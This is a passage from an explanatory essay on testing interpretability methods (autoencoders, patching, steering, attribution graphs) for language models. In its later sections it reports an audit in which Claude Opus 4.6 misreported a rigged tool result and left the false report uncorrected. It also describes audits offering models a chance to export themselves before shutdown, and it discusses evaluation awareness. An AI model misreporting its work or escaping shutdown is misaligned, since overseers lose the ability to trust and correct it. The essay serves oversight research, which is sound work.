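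Šekrst and Geld apply the same reasoning to evaluation awareness. The three changes show that something in the model differs between tests and real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested. An activation that represents artificial wording or a benchmark's format could respond in the same way. Steering does not settle the question, because pushing activations toward "this is a test" could add mentions of tests to the explanations regardless of what the model believes.

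The objection is correct that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation, but true statements may still have an advantage. If an activation contains information about a plan, an accurate statement of the plan may well help the reconstructor more than an inaccurate one. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does, and by how much.

### A line-up with one false claim

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran such an experiment on a published NLA for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 40 conversations, he treated the NLA's explanation of one activation as the true account and compared it with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor turned each account into an activation, and the account whose activation was closest in direction to the original ranked first.

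In the easy version, the alternatives were explanations of activations from other conversations. In the hard version, another model had edited the true explanation to make one claim false. For example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" and left every other word unchanged.

| Rivals | How often the true account won |
|---|---|
| Explanations of other activations | 320 of 320 comparisons |
| The same explanation with one false claim | 60.2% |
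| Guessing | 50% |

The 95 percent interval for the 60.2 percent figure runs from about 47 to 73, so it includes chance. We would expect this from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since the explanations identified the activation perfectly but hardly distinguished a true account from a slightly false one. There may still be a weak preference for truth, because accounts with one word swapped mechanically, with no intent to change the meaning, won and lost about equally often.

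The reconstructor was more sensitive to wording than to truth. A single false claim increased its error by 0.06 degrees on average, whereas a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Replacing the account with that of another activation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

An important weakness of the experiment is that it assumes the NLA's own explanation is true, and NLAs often get details wrong. If the claim the editor changed was already false, the experiment compared two false accounts, and a win for either would mean nothing. Such cases would pull the result toward 50 percent. The experiment also covers only one small model, and its main comparison uses only 35 conversations.

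Denamganaï could check only claims about the input text, so all the false claims were about that text. An investigator can catch such errors by reading the conversation. The result doesn't directly measure the accuracy of claims about a model's plans or intentions, where NLAs might do better or worse, but it gives no reason to trust those claims more.

### Replies and remedies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they then test with steering, training data or attribution graphs, as they did in a case where a model ignored a tool's result. They do not claim that a good reconstruction proves an explanation correct. They also argue that an NLA has an advantage over questioning an oracle or the model itself, because a question can hint at its answer. An NLA's verbalizer receives one activation and no question, so it has less to guess from.

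Šekrst and Geld accept that this is sound practice, but they worry that explanations are hardest to confirm where confirmation matters most. Researchers could check the explanation of the language switching against training data, but no such record shows whether an ordinary model has a hidden objective. They also fear that readers outside the field will treat fluent explanations as testimony, especially when Anthropic's announcement describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text".

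One proposal is to separate statements that identify an activation from statements about what it does, and to mark the latter as hypotheses until someone tests them. The NLA can help with the test. The investigator edits one statement and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score gave that statement no support. If it does change, she can use the difference between the two reconstructions as a steering vector and see whether the model behaves as the statement predicts.

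Training already rewards explanations from which the activation can be rebuilt. Denamganaï proposes also rewarding those that favour a true account over a false one. This would address the cause of the problem, but it requires accounts known to be true. These are feasible to supply for claims about the input text but much harder for claims about intentions.

### Rules for reading a description

Suppose an investigator uses an NLA on the question with the expert's hint. Just before the model answers C, the explanation describes a user who relies on an authority and quotes a "Dr Hill" who recommends C.

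An investigator should give more weight to an explanation's theme than to its details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general subject of a text were right more often than names and quotations. For example, if an explanation mentions a Dr Hill who doesn't appear in the prompt, the name is made up, but the reference to authority may still be accurate.

Next, she can look for the theme at other positions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared explanations across the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But repetition isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer wrote all the explanations and neighbouring activations contain much of the same information. To check whether the verbalizer tends to mention authority even without the hint, she can run it on the plain prompt. If it mentions authority just as often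 there, the hint doesn't explain the theme.

She usually can't read an explanation of every position. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so explaining a whole 10,000-token conversation would take about five million. If the explanations she samples don't mention the expert, that is weak evidence that the hint had no effect, just as the absence of signs of suspicion in the blackmail test was weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

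Finally, she should confirm the theme by another method. Matched prompts can show whether the hint changes the answer. She can also test whether this activation contributes to the answer by changing "expert" to "passer-by" in the explanation, turning the edit into a steering vector, and checking whether the model chooses C less often than with a random vector of the same size. If it doesn't, she can report that the description mentions an authority, but not that deference to authority produced the answer.

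## Testing an explanation by changing internal activity

A probe or an NLA explanation may show that a model's activations carry information about an expert's hint. The hint may still have had no effect on the answer, because a network can carry information that its later layers never use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt contains a hint and 0 if it doesn't, and the second measures how well the facts support C. If the later layers use only the second number, a probe can always detect the hint from the first number, but changing that number will never change the answer.

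Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it, as long as they remove it from the model and not just from the probe. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features of an agent's activations to predict whether its next step required a tool, such as a search for market data. To find out which features mattered, they set a few of the highest-ranked ones to zero and ran the probe again. As they point out, this tests only what the probe relies on, because the model never ran with the changed features. To test the model, they would have to change the features while it generated its response and see whether it still called the tool.

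### Woodward's account of causes

The philosopher James Woodward analyses causation in terms of such experiments, holding that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y, at least in some circumstances. The intervention must set X regardless of what normally determines it, and must affect Y only through X. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because moving the needle by hand wouldn't bring on a storm.

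"Alone" means that the intervention may affect Y only through X. Whatever lies between X and Y still has to change, because that is how X affects Y.

An investigator can easily keep everything before the point of intervention the same, apart from rounding, by running the same prompt through the same weights. Specifying X is harder. If X is "the activation at layer 20 and position 7", she can replace exactly those numbers. But if X is "the information that an expert favours C", she has to change that information without changing anything else those numbers encode.

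Superposition makes this harder because feature directions are not exactly perpendicular. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. If the directions for "expert" and "formal writing" have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units along the first also adds 3 units along the second, so a change in the answer might come from the "formal writing" feature.

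### Ablation, patching, steering and graphs

Investigators have four main procedures, all of which require white-box access:

| Procedure | What the investigator changes | What an effect on the answer suggests | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes a component's output, or one direction from an activation | The model needed it for this answer | A neutral value to put in its place |
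| Activation patching | Copies an activation from one run into another | A difference between the prompts affects the answer through this activation | Matched prompts whose tokens line up |
| Steering | Adds a vector to activations | A push in this direction is enough to change the answer | Examples with and without the concept |
| Attribution graph, then intervention | Suppresses or replaces features that the graph links to the answer | The proposed steps correctly predict the effects of changes | A trained substitute for part of the network |

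In an ablation, the investigator has to choose what to leave in place of the activity she removes. If *v̂* is a direction of length 1, the activation *h* has a component along it of *h* · *v̂*. She can set this component to a chosen value *m*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v̂*) *v̂* + *m* *v̂*

The simplest choice is *m* = 0, but zero may be an unusual value for the component. If the component is normally about 8 on prompts without a hint and 14 on prompts with one, setting it to 8 removes the difference due to the hint. Setting it to 0 instead creates a state that neither kind of prompt produces.

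An ablation can also change the answer by damaging a general ability, such as reading the question, so the investigator should check whether the model still answers unrelated questions correctly.

### A patching experiment in numbers

Suppose an investigator wants to find where the expert's hint affects the computation. Her clean prompt contains the line "A passer-by indicates the answer is C", and her altered prompt replaces the passer-by with an expert. She words the two lines so that they contain the same number of tokens, and measures the score of B minus the score of C. She then takes three steps:

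1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the altered prompt and record the difference in scores.
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the same layer and position.

| Run | Score of B minus score of C |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4.0 |
| Altered prompt | −2.0 |
| Altered prompt with one activation from the clean run | 2.5 |

The expert lowered the difference by 6.0, and the patch raised it by 4.5, so it restored this share of the effect:

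[2.5 − (−2.0)] / [4.0 − (−2.0)] = 4.5 / 6.0 = 75%

The percentage of the effect that a patch restores depends on the scale used to measure it. If B and C are the only possible answers, the probability of B is 98 percent on the clean prompt, 12 percent on the altered one and 92 percent after the patch. On the probability scale, the patch restored 93 percent of the effect.

The investigator can repeat the third step for every layer and position to map where the difference matters. The percentages on such a map needn't sum to 100, because components can pass information to one another or duplicate one another's work. The table shows three ways in which two components, A and B, could be arranged if patching both restores 75 percent:

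| Arrangement | Patch A | Patch B | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B add separate contributions | 30% | 45% | 75% |
| A passes the information to B | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Either one is enough to carry the expert's influence | 0% | 0% | 75% |

In the second row, the separate percentages sum to 150 because the two patches interrupt the same chain at different points. In the third row, someone who patched one component at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Copying activations from the altered run into the clean one instead would reveal the duplication, because either component could introduce the expert's influence by itself. A percentage can also be negative if the patch removes activity that was counteracting the hint.

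### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Patching shows where a difference matters, but not which steps lead to the answer. To study those steps, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answered "Austin". The same answer could come from two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or from a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

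The attribution graph showed features for Texas becoming active before the answer. These features and others for naming a capital raised the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model may have used an association between the two cities as well as the two steps through Texas.

Šekrst and Geld write that the graph by itself is only a hypothesis. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features at the strengths they had recorded on a similar question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although Dallas was still in the prompt.

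The two-step explanation predicts this answer, whereas a memorised association between Dallas and Austin does not. If the California features had only made words about California more likely, "California" or "Los Angeles" would also have been natural outputs. "Sacramento" suggests that the part of the computation that selects a capital worked as usual, but for California instead of Texas.

The California features might still promote "Sacramento" regardless of the question. An investigator could check this by making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city, where the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles. The swap also doesn't measure how much the original answer depended on the Texas features rather than on the direct path. To measure this, she could suppress the Texas features without replacing them and record how far the score of "Austin" falls.

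### The substitute behind the graph

The features in the Dallas graph come from a substitute for part of Claude. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder as the substitute. Each of its features reads the input to the MLP at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to predict these outputs accurately with few active features.

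Replacing all the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions produces a complete but rough substitute for the original model. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, reports that the best substitute had the same most probable next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts.

To draw a graph for one prompt, researchers use a local version that corrects these errors by adding back whatever the transcoder failed to predict, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains. This version therefore reproduces the original outputs on that prompt, but the corrections appear in the graph as error nodes that nobody can interpret. It also keeps the original attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Researchers can do this with open models too, using *circuit-tracer*, a PyPI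 package that computes the graphs from ready-made transcoders and lets the user set features to new values.

A substitute can match the original's outputs but reach them by different steps. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful*, a forum post about a one-week research project, shows this in a toy network whose real steps the researchers knew. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to every later layer, so it can predict the result of the second step directly from the input to the first. Training penalises active features, so it favours one such feature over two in sequence. The resulting graph shows several single steps in parallel where the network has a chain of steps. The post also reports preliminary evidence that cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes give very different accounts of the same behaviour in real language models.

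If the transcoder for Claude were unfaithful in this way, its graph might have left out Texas and shown only the path from Dallas to Austin. The result of the swap makes the opposite error, where the graph shows a Texas step that Claude doesn't have, less likely. Lindsey and colleagues changed the transcoder's features but took the answer from Claude itself, and features that corresponded to nothing in Claude would probably not have led it to answer "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept that this reduces the problem, but point out that the features still belong to the transcoder.

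Interventions can therefore support a step that appears in a graph, but they don't reveal steps that the graph omits. An investigator can look for missing steps by rebuilding the graph with a different kind of transcoder and checking how much of the answer depends on the error nodes.

### Concept vectors from recursive feature machines

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. Looking for a single direction that represents a concept across many prompts is quicker. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) does this for 512 concepts, including fears (of marriage or buttons, for example), moods, expert roles, personas and fondness for particular places.

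For the concept of a conspiracy theorist, the researchers recorded activations on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. They then trained a recursive feature machine to tell the two groups apart. This is an algorithm that fits a predictor *f*, works out which directions in activation space its predictions are most sensitive to, gives those directions more weight, and fits the predictor again. It measures the sensitivity with a matrix that averages over the *n* recorded activations *x*ᵢ:

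*M* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ

The gradient ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) points in the direction where the prediction rises fastest. The concept vector is the leading eigenvector of *M*, the direction along which predictions change most on average. If *f* were 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, the gradient would be (3, 1) everywhere, and the concept vector would point the same way.

The researchers compute a separate vector for each layer and add the vectors to the model's activations as it generates text. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor. The researchers could not test the method on closed models such as Claude. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. According to ScienceBlog's *Peeking Inside the Secret Lives of AI Chatbots*, steering worked for about 80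 percent of the concepts in Llama 3.3 70B and about 63 percent in Llama 3.1 70B.

A direction that distinguishes two groups of prompts can also steer a model, which is surprising because the two tasks can require different directions. Suppose each English sentence has an activation of (0, *y*), with *y* between 0 and 10, and its Chinese translation has an activation of (1, *y* + 5). The first number separates the languages perfectly, so a probe could use the direction (1, 0). But changing an English sentence's activation into that of its translation requires adding (1, 5). Adding (1, 0) would give the activation of some other sentence's translation, or a point that corresponds to no sentence.

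The researchers made real models answer English questions in Chinese by adding one fixed vector at each layer. In the preprint, they also steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. They ran 15 of the translations that GPT-4o had given top marks. Fourteen worked and passed the tests, and the other did after they removed a stray bracket. They describe the link between detecting a concept and steering with it as a fundamental open question.

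Radhakrishnan told MIT News that models "have these concepts in them, but they're not all actively exposed". The experiments support this in the sense that steering a model along the right direction can make it write from any of hundreds of perspectives. They don't show whether any of these concepts contributed to an answer the model gave without steering, which is usually what an investigator wants to know.

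Nor does a failure to steer show that a concept is absent. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested the same 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B and varied which token's activations they used to compute the vectors. Every prompt ended with the same few formatting tokens, which carry no content of their own:

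| Token used to compute the vectors | Fears steered | Moods steered | Average over the five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker that opens the header for the reply | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The marker that closes this header | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Chosen separately for each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

For the last row, they chose the token with the highest attention to the phrase introducing the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Success rose to about 95 percent when they also used attention to grade the training examples and select the layers to steer. An investigator who used only the closing marker would have concluded that the model had no usable direction for most fears.

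### Activations the model would never produce

Setting activations to zero or adding a strong steering vector can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce. If the answer then changes, the cause may be general disruption rather than the removal or addition of a concept.

One precaution is to set the strength of the push relative to normal activity. *From Stories to Features (2026)* adds a vector of length *α* × *n̄*, where *n̄* is the average activation length at that layer, and tests values of *α* from 0.1 to 0.5. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a study of steering with sparse autoencoders, found that the best strength was about half the usual activation length, and only a narrow range around it worked well.

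Disruption can also show up in the output. *From Stories to Features* uses a judge model to score each steered response from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the prompt and for fluency, then takes the harmonic mean of the three scores. An incoherent response that scores 0 for fluency gets 0 overall, even if it strongly expresses the concept, while an ordinary average could give it up to 1.33.

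The main control is to add other vectors of the same length, some random and some for unrelated concepts. These vectors need as much tuning as the vector under test. For one set of examples in the *Science* paper's preprint, the researchers chose among twelve combinations of six strengths and two sets of layers. If a random vector had an independent 5 percent chance of producing the desired answer at each combination, it would have a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

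An investigator can avoid arbitrary values by copying activity from a real run, but even this can create an artificial state if she copies only part of an activation. Makelov and colleagues identified this problem in work that Williams and colleagues list among the significant critiques of mechanistic interpretability. Suppose an activation has two numbers:

| State | First number (later layers ignore it) | Second number (raises the score of B) |
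|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 0 |
| Altered run | −1 | 0 |
| Altered run, patched only along the direction (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Altered run, patched with the whole clean activation | 1 | 0 |

The partial patch raises the score of B by making the second number 1, a value it had in neither run. The investigator might conclude that her direction carried the difference between the prompts, when it only activated an unused route to the answer. The full patch has no effect, which reveals the mistake. If copying part of an activation has more effect than copying all of it, she should suspect that the partial copy has put the model in an artificial state.

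### Compensation by other components

Ablating an important component may have little effect. For example, one attention head might add 3.0 to the score of B, while a second head adds 2.5 only if the first is missing. Ablating the first head would then lower the score by just 0.5.

To expose the compensation, the investigator can ablate the first head while holding the second at its value from the ordinary run. The score then falls by the full 3.0. She can also ablate both heads together. Both the 0.5 and the 3.0 are correct. The 0.5 is how much the score would change if the model lost the head, and the 3.0 is how much the head contributed directly when nothing was missing. Woodward's account allows for both, because it defines a direct cause as one that makes a difference when the investigator holds the other variables fixed.

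Models may also recover from steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, reports this in Llama 3.3 70B and warns that steering may become less reliable in more capable models, though it calls for better experiments on larger ones. An investigator who checks only the final answer could miss an effect that appeared and then faded. To detect such an effect, she can compare steered and unsteered runs at several points in the text and measure whether later layers cancel the vector she added.

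### Vectors that carry more than their name

An investigator who subtracts activations on passer-by prompts from activations on expert prompts might name the result "deference to experts", but the result will also contain anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as formality or education.

In an example from the preprint of the *Science* paper, the researchers computed vectors to make Llama 3.1 8B interpret "Newton" as either Cam Newton, the American football player, or Isaac Newton. With vectors from the recursive feature machine, the model correctly described Cam Newton's football career. With vectors from principal component analysis, a simpler method, it described a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers. Those vectors seem to have represented something like "famous athlete". With vectors from linear regression, the model described Isaac Newton's laws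 of motion and then credited him with inventing the first baseball.

The location of the push can matter too. Steering usually changes the running total that each layer reads and adds to, which combines information from the whole network. *Steering at the Source (2026)* argues that this can amplify unrelated noise. It instead steers personas by intervening on a few attention heads in one layer, where it reports that persona features arise.

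To find out which concept a vector represents, an investigator needs prompts on which the possible concepts would have different effects. Suppose a vector might represent either deference to experts or formal wording. If it represents deference, pushing the model's activity away from it should weaken the effect of a casually worded hint from an expert, but not that of a formally worded hint from a passer-by. The investigator can also recompute the vector from examples by a different writer, who is unlikely to have introduced the same accidental differences. If the two vectors have different effects, at least one of them represents more than the intended concept.

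### Steering with a concept that was not in use

Changing a model's behaviour by strengthening a concept inside it doesn't show that the concept caused the model's ordinary behaviour. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude, and the model began to claim that it was the bridge. This was clearly not evidence that the feature had been shaping Claude's ordinary descriptions of itself. Investigators can easily make this mistake when the concept is a more plausible cause. For example, if pushing a model toward "defer to experts" makes it choose C, they may conclude that deference also explains why it chose C before the push.

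As a control, the investigator can measure the activation's component along the same direction in runs without steering. Suppose it averages 8.0 on prompts with the passer-by and 8.1 on prompts with the expert, while the steering vector adds 15. The expert barely changes the activation in this direction, so the steering result provides little evidence about the expert's effect. Suppose instead that the expert raises the component from 8 to 14. The investigator can then set it back to 8 and check whether the model returns to B. If it does, she has evidence that the model used this direction on the prompt she is trying to explain.

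Some developers avoid having to estimate the direction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a built-in concept module, whose concept vectors are parameters the model uses. Steering with such a vector is less likely to activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, but it doesn't show that the concept influenced a particular answer, because a model can have a concept available without using it every time.

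### What makes an activation a representation

Researchers often say that an activation "represents" Texas or an expert's opinion. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for such claims about language models. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

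| Condition | How to test it for the expert's hint |
|---|---|
| Information | A probe distinguishes expert prompts from passer-by prompts, including ones with new wording |
| Use | Removing the difference that the probe detects makes the model choose C less often |
| Possible error | The activation can indicate an expert when there is none, and the model then answers as if there were one |

The condition about error separates representation from correlation. Smoke is correlated with fire, though smoke without fire isn't a mistake. But a map is wrong if it shows a bridge that isn't there, and someone who uses it will go the wrong way.

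The swap that produced "Sacramento" is relevant to this condition because the prompt concerned a city in Texas, but the altered activations indicated California, and the model answered accordingly. A critic could object that Lindsey and colleagues forced the error, just as anyone can force a gauge to show the wrong value. Errors that a model makes by itself would be better evidence. Suppose a model gives Salem as the capital of the state where Stephen King was born. He was born in Portland, Maine, so the right answer is Augusta, and the model may have confused the city with Portland, Oregon. If features for Oregon are active, and replacing them with features for Maine changes the answer to "Augusta", the investigator has found a misrepresentation that the experiment did not cause.

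Williams and colleagues recommend distinguishing the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, which is what it represents. Interventions act on vehicles, so a researcher who replaces the "Texas" features knows exactly which numbers she changed, but those features could represent "Texas", "a southern state" or "the area around Dallas". She can narrow this down by checking whether the same features are active for Houston, and whether replacing them also changes the answer to a question about the state's governor, though more than one interpretation may still fit all the results.

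An activation can meet all three conditions without being a belief. The metal strip in an old thermostat also meets them, since it bends with the temperature, switches the heating on and off, and gives a false reading if someone holds a match to it.

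## Judging between rival explanations

Interventions can rule out some explanations of a model's behaviour and still leave several possible. Anthropic's auditors faced this problem when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. The model had made a false statement, and they had to work out whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

### The tool that returned 492

An automated audit found that Claude sometimes claimed a tool had returned the expected result when it had returned a wrong or surprising one. Anthropic describes an example in the system card, the safety report published with the model. A user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

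There were reasons to suspect deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that Claude's instructions required it to report results accurately but described the tool's output as hidden from the user. Such a user could not have checked Claude's report. An early look at Claude's activations also showed sparse-autoencoder features related to bugs and deception.

The auditors considered two explanations. Claude might have noticed that the tool returned 492 and set out to mislead the user. Or it might have worked out 491 while reading the problem, and then copied this cached answer instead of the tool's.

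Descriptions from an NLA suggested that Claude had calculated 491 in advance and looked back at it when replying. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where Claude gave the false result. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for "ends in 91" was active on the user's problem, before Claude had called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the reply, but the precomputed answer had more influence.

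The features for deception became active after Claude had written 491. A language model generates text from left to right, so activity at a later token can't have caused an earlier token. An activation oracle also described the response as deceptive just after the false result. When the auditors had Claude write the user's next message, it produced questions like "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that Claude copied a cached answer and only then recognised its report as misleading.

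The cached answer explains well why Claude wrote 491 rather than 492, but it doesn't explain why Claude left the false report uncorrected after registering the discrepancy. That second question is arguably closer to what people mean by deception. A plan to deceive that the tools failed to detect also remains possible, though the evidence doesn't require one.

Anthropic's claim that Claude interpreted its own behaviour as deceptive is less well supported, because Claude might react the same way to a false statement by anyone. An auditor could check this by showing Claude the same exchange, presented as a transcript from another model. If the deception features were just as active, that would be evidence that Claude recognises false reports, but not that it had any particular attitude to its own.

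### When many explanations fit

Underdetermination occurs when the same evidence fits several incompatible explanations. Further experiments could probably distinguish between the two accounts of Claude's report. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a case that is harder to resolve, in a network small enough for them to check every candidate explanation.

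The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed a function called XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR:

| Input A | Input B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

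A network could calculate "A or B" and "A and B", and output 1 when only the first is true. Or it could calculate "A but not B" and "B but not A", and output 1 when either is true. Both procedures give the same outputs, so only the intermediate steps can show which one the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues looked for those steps in two ways. They first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logical steps that matched their activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, about 45,500 in total.

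They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate procedures and searching for neurons that behaved like the steps of each. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure, so even these interventions did not narrow the possible explanations to one.

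Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in this experiment had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. In a separate experiment, training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four made no significant further difference.

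These totals partly depend on how Méloux and colleagues count. They treat two explanations as incompatible if the explanations place the same procedure in different neurons, so some of these pairs agree on how the network computes XOR. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise they added, whereas an explanation of a language model has to fit a huge variety of prompts. They accept that the problem may not apply to language models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

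Rival explanations of the same model have already appeared in published research. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two groups who studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid but inconsistent accounts of its mechanism.

### Good enough for a stated use

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. An engineer who wants to change the XOR network's output could use either procedure, because each correctly predicts what happens when she alters the neurons matched to it.

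Makelov and colleagues objected that patching part of an activation can activate an unused route. Wu and colleagues defended the method by arguing, among other things, that the resulting explanation still let researchers predict and control the model. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide up a network, which reflects a related view called explanatory pluralism. The best division for controlling a network's outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception.

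This reply works only if the investigator names the use in advance and tests the explanation under the conditions of that use. Suppose a developer wants Claude to misreport fewer tool results. Based on the cached-answer explanation, the developer could train it on examples where the tool's result contradicts the model's prediction, then check whether the errors become rarer. A bank deciding whether to let Claude report on its accounts needs to know what Claude does when a false report would bring some advantage, and the cached-answer and planned-deception explanations give different predictions for that case.

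### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that evidence supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. By this standard, finding 491 in Claude's activations before the tool call is weaker evidence for a cached answer than it seems, because Claude would also have needed to know the right answer if it had planned to replace a wrong result with it. The absence of deception-related activity before the answer is more useful, because planned deception should probably have produced some.

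More severe tests would help distinguish the two explanations. An investigator could tell Claude that the user sees the tool's output. False reports should then become less common if Claude was taking advantage of a user who couldn't check, but stay about as common if a cached answer was interfering. Or she could choose problems that Claude can't solve without the tool. Claude would then have no correct answer to copy, so if the cached-answer explanation is right, it should usually report what the tool returned.

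Searches that find nothing also need this scrutiny. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which models had a task and an unforced opportunity to weaken some control over themselves. In one scenario, a model could export itself before a shutdown. Several models scored 0, but the transcripts showed that they had not noticed the shutdown would interrupt their work, so they never considered exporting themselves. A model willing to copy itself would also have scored 0 if it had missed the opportunity. To make the test more severe, the investigator would have to confirm that the model understood its situation, or count only the runs in which it did.

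### Choosing between explanations that pass the same tests

When rival explanations have passed the same tests, an investigator can compare their other qualities. *Evaluating Explanations* draws these qualities, which it calls explanatory virtues, from several philosophical traditions and argues that they are signs of truth as well as conveniences. An explanation must be falsifiable and describe causes to be considered at all, but the paper gives the most weight to three other virtues.

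An explanation is fruitful if it correctly predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed. The cached-answer explanation would be more fruitful if it correctly predicted which new problems lead to false reports.

An explanation is hard to vary, a standard that comes from the physicist David Deutsch, if changing it to accommodate awkward results makes it worse. The paper scores an explanation *E* by how probable it makes the evidence, less a penalty for complexity:

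*hv*(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

An explanation *E* can be scored as log₂ Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*), where Acc(*E*) is the probability of the observed data if *E* is true and *k*(*E*) is the complexity of *E* in bits. The explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers this score. For example, someone might defend the explanation that Claude planned a deception by adding that Claude hid the plan from every tool. If the addition takes 10 bits to state and improves the fit by only 3 bits, the score falls by 7. The addition is also suspect because it could protect the explanation from almost any negative result.

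Simplicity is harder to apply because different ways of measuring it can favour different explanations. Suppose a dictionary of a million features describes an activation with five features, and a dictionary of a thousand describes it with eight. The first description is simpler if we count features. But picking one item from a million takes about 20 bits and picking one from a thousand takes about 10, so the first description takes roughly 100 bits and the second roughly 80, which makes the second simpler if we count bits.

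The simplest account of a network also may not be the true one, because training rewards correct outputs and not procedures that people find simple. When Claude explained how it added two numbers, it described carrying the one, which is arguably simpler than the two parallel calculations it actually used. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, even for their tiny network, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it involves one more neuron than another.

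The paper also favours explanations that connect several observations. For example, suppose an explanation gives two observations a probability of 0.5 each. If they were unrelated, the probability of both would be 0.25, so an explanation that gives the pair a probability of 0.4 connects them. According to the paper, current work on circuits does poorly on this criterion because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time.

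### Agreement between methods

The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent methods detect it. Each method may be unreliable, but methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to produce the same error. Wimsatt also warned that a result can seem robust when it isn't, because the methods share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true.

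Several methods indicated that Claude associated its false report with deception, but they were not fully independent. The activation oracle and the NLA both started from copies of Claude. Like the sparse autoencoder, they read activations from tokens after a visibly false statement. All three results could therefore reflect that statement, whether or not Claude regarded the falsehood as its own. Having Claude write the user's next message doesn't require reading activations, but it uses the same model and transcript.

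The evidence about Claude's language switching was more varied because it included faulty training examples as well as descriptions of activations. Those examples were in the training data whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

### What a failed search is worth

The value of a second method can be calculated. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has some hidden behaviour. Her search detects the behaviour in 60 percent of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5 percent of models that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the behaviour and 900 would not:

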